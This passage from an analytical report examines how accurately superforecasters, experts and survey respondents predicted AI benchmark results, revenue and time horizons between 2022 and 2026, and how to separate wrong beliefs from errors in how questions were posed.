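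The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so a general habit of expecting little change can't explain why they underestimated AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

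Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

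Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. An analyst who asks for a distribution should therefore also compute one from the trend. The trend may not help much with AI benchmarks, though, because a single model can break it.

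In mid-2022, one model, Minerva, raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50% (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The year before, Steinhardt, an AI researcher, had commissioned forecasts from the forecasting platform Hypermind, which predicted 12.7%. He then made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the result on MMLU, another benchmark, at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's predicted range included the MATH result, but the MMLU result was far outside it. Steinhardt points out that his good record rests on only two outcomes.

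We can't yet tell from people's short-term accuracy whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the XPT, the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The 2025 survey

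Forecasters did better in a later survey. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasts about AI, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030.

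The benchmarks covered machine learning research (RE-Bench, where 1 is the score of a human expert), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), cybersecurity (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each forecast.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
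|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

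The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking skills. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the lab were less accurate. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of the level forecast.

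The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these answers is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though this is based on only three questions.

The intervals were much better calibrated than those in the laboratory studies of overprecision. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 684 intervals contained the outcome, almost matching the stated 80%. For revenue and public concern together, the figure was 65%. These averages are less reliable than the number of intervals suggests, because all respondents were forecasting the same seven outcomes. If they had all given the same interval for a question, coverage for that question would have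 been either 0% or 100%. Only about a third of respondents gave the optional intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, and the coverage figure may still be based on the lower score.

This survey's results are compatible with the XPT's, because XPT participants forecast two or more years ahead, while these respondents forecast one year ahead, followed AI closely and already expected fast progress. Even so, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no better than those who expected it later, who scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

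### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panelists have also underestimated near-term progress, at least on one benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. Panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, about five years earlier than expected, and the institute says the 2026 question will resolve at that level or higher.

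But the benchmark is small. A reader commented that it had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points, and 14% is about two problems. When the question was asked, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five. The reader therefore thought that AI's overall ability had improved less than the jump in the best score suggests. That is a fair point about AI progress, but the experts were wrong about the best single score, which is what they were forecasting.

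In Wave 8, the panelists forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

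The question is about the longest horizon achieved in 2026, so that result already exceeds the public's median and is 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that progress is still rapid and is getting harder to measure, so the final figure will probably be above all three medians.

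The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' answer is hard to reconcile with their forecast that the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That growth means a doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 hours to eight in 2030 means a doubling every two and a half years or more. Some experts may have had reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown, but others may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

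The outcome itself is uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its limit was. If the 80% horizon is anywhere near as uncertain, a difference of 24 minutes is almost no evidence of who forecast better.

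A benchmark result may also differ from what forecasters care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in the daily work of OpenAI and Google than METR's chart suggests. It says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's data implied. If so, a forecaster who was too cautious about the benchmark could still be too optimistic about real work.

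### Wrong beliefs and wrong questions

A forecast can score badly because the forecaster's expectations were wrong or because the question, the software or the fitted curve introduced errors. A better elicitation procedure would have removed only the second kind of error, and the score alone doesn't show which kind occurred.

The strongest test is to ask similar people in different ways and then compare their answers with the outcome. In 2016, ESPAI randomly assigned respondents to questions with fixed probabilities or fixed years. Levermore could not compare the two in 2023 because the nearest fixed year was three years away, but that ten-year deadline passed in 2026. One group gave ten years as the median wait for an AI song to reach the American top 40, which implies a 50% chance within ten years. The other group put that chance at 27.5%. The first group's squared error is 0.25 whether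 or not it happened in time, while the second group's is 0.53 if it did and 0.08 if it did not.

An analyst can now compare the groups across all 32 tasks. Because respondents were assigned at random, a consistent difference in the groups' scores would come from how the questions were asked. If both groups made large errors in the same direction, their beliefs would be the likelier cause. The difference between the groups may be small, because question form has a less regular effect for narrow tasks than for HLMI. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that asking about fixed years produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same for three.

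Comparing people's answers to the same question before and after they learn more about AI isolates changes in belief. In the XPT's first stage, superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be 55% or lower. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva. They gave much higher forecasts in the final stage. During the 2025 survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was around 10% above.

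An analyst can separate the two errors when they occur together, as with revenue in the 2025 survey. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it was months out of date, and the real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's starting value. Multiplying the correct value by 3.4 would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated number can account for about $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. The remaining $8 billion or so comes from underestimating growth, since revenue reached 4.8 times the correct starting value. This split assumes that forecasters multiplied the number they saw, as many of their written explanations suggest.

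The software can also cause errors. A participant in the Hypermind forecasts recalled that an earlier version limited how wide a distribution could be. Such a limit would explain why outcomes fell outside the distributions, but not why the distributions were centred too low. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5% when Steinhardt had already worked out that combining two known methods would give 74.2%. The participant also remembered that the site showed current scores, which could have anchored people who knew little about AI. The organisers would have to hide the scores from some forecasters to test this.

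Some forecasts can reveal a problem with the survey method before the outcome is known. A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest that its designers thought possible. Epoch AI suspects that these respondents had not considered the limit. A survey could show the maximum next to the question and ask anyone who exceeds it to explain why.

Comparing intervals with medians helps to distinguish intervals that were too narrow from forecasts that were centred in the wrong place. If people's intervals were generally too narrow, many would miss the outcome even when the median was right. In the 2025 survey, the medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and 87% and 77% of the 80% intervals, respectively, contained the outcome. Coverage was lowest for revenue, where the median was furthest below the outcome. This suggests that the main error was in where people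 centred their forecasts. The question's wording could also have contributed, since an outdated starting value shifts the centre too.

Decomposing a forecast also helps locate wrong beliefs. Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra's date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and reviewers could trace much of the error to her forecast of algorithmic progress.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. If the organisers also randomly assigned participants within each group to different forms of the same question, they could learn within two years how much of the forecasting error comes from who is forecasting and how much from the form of the question.
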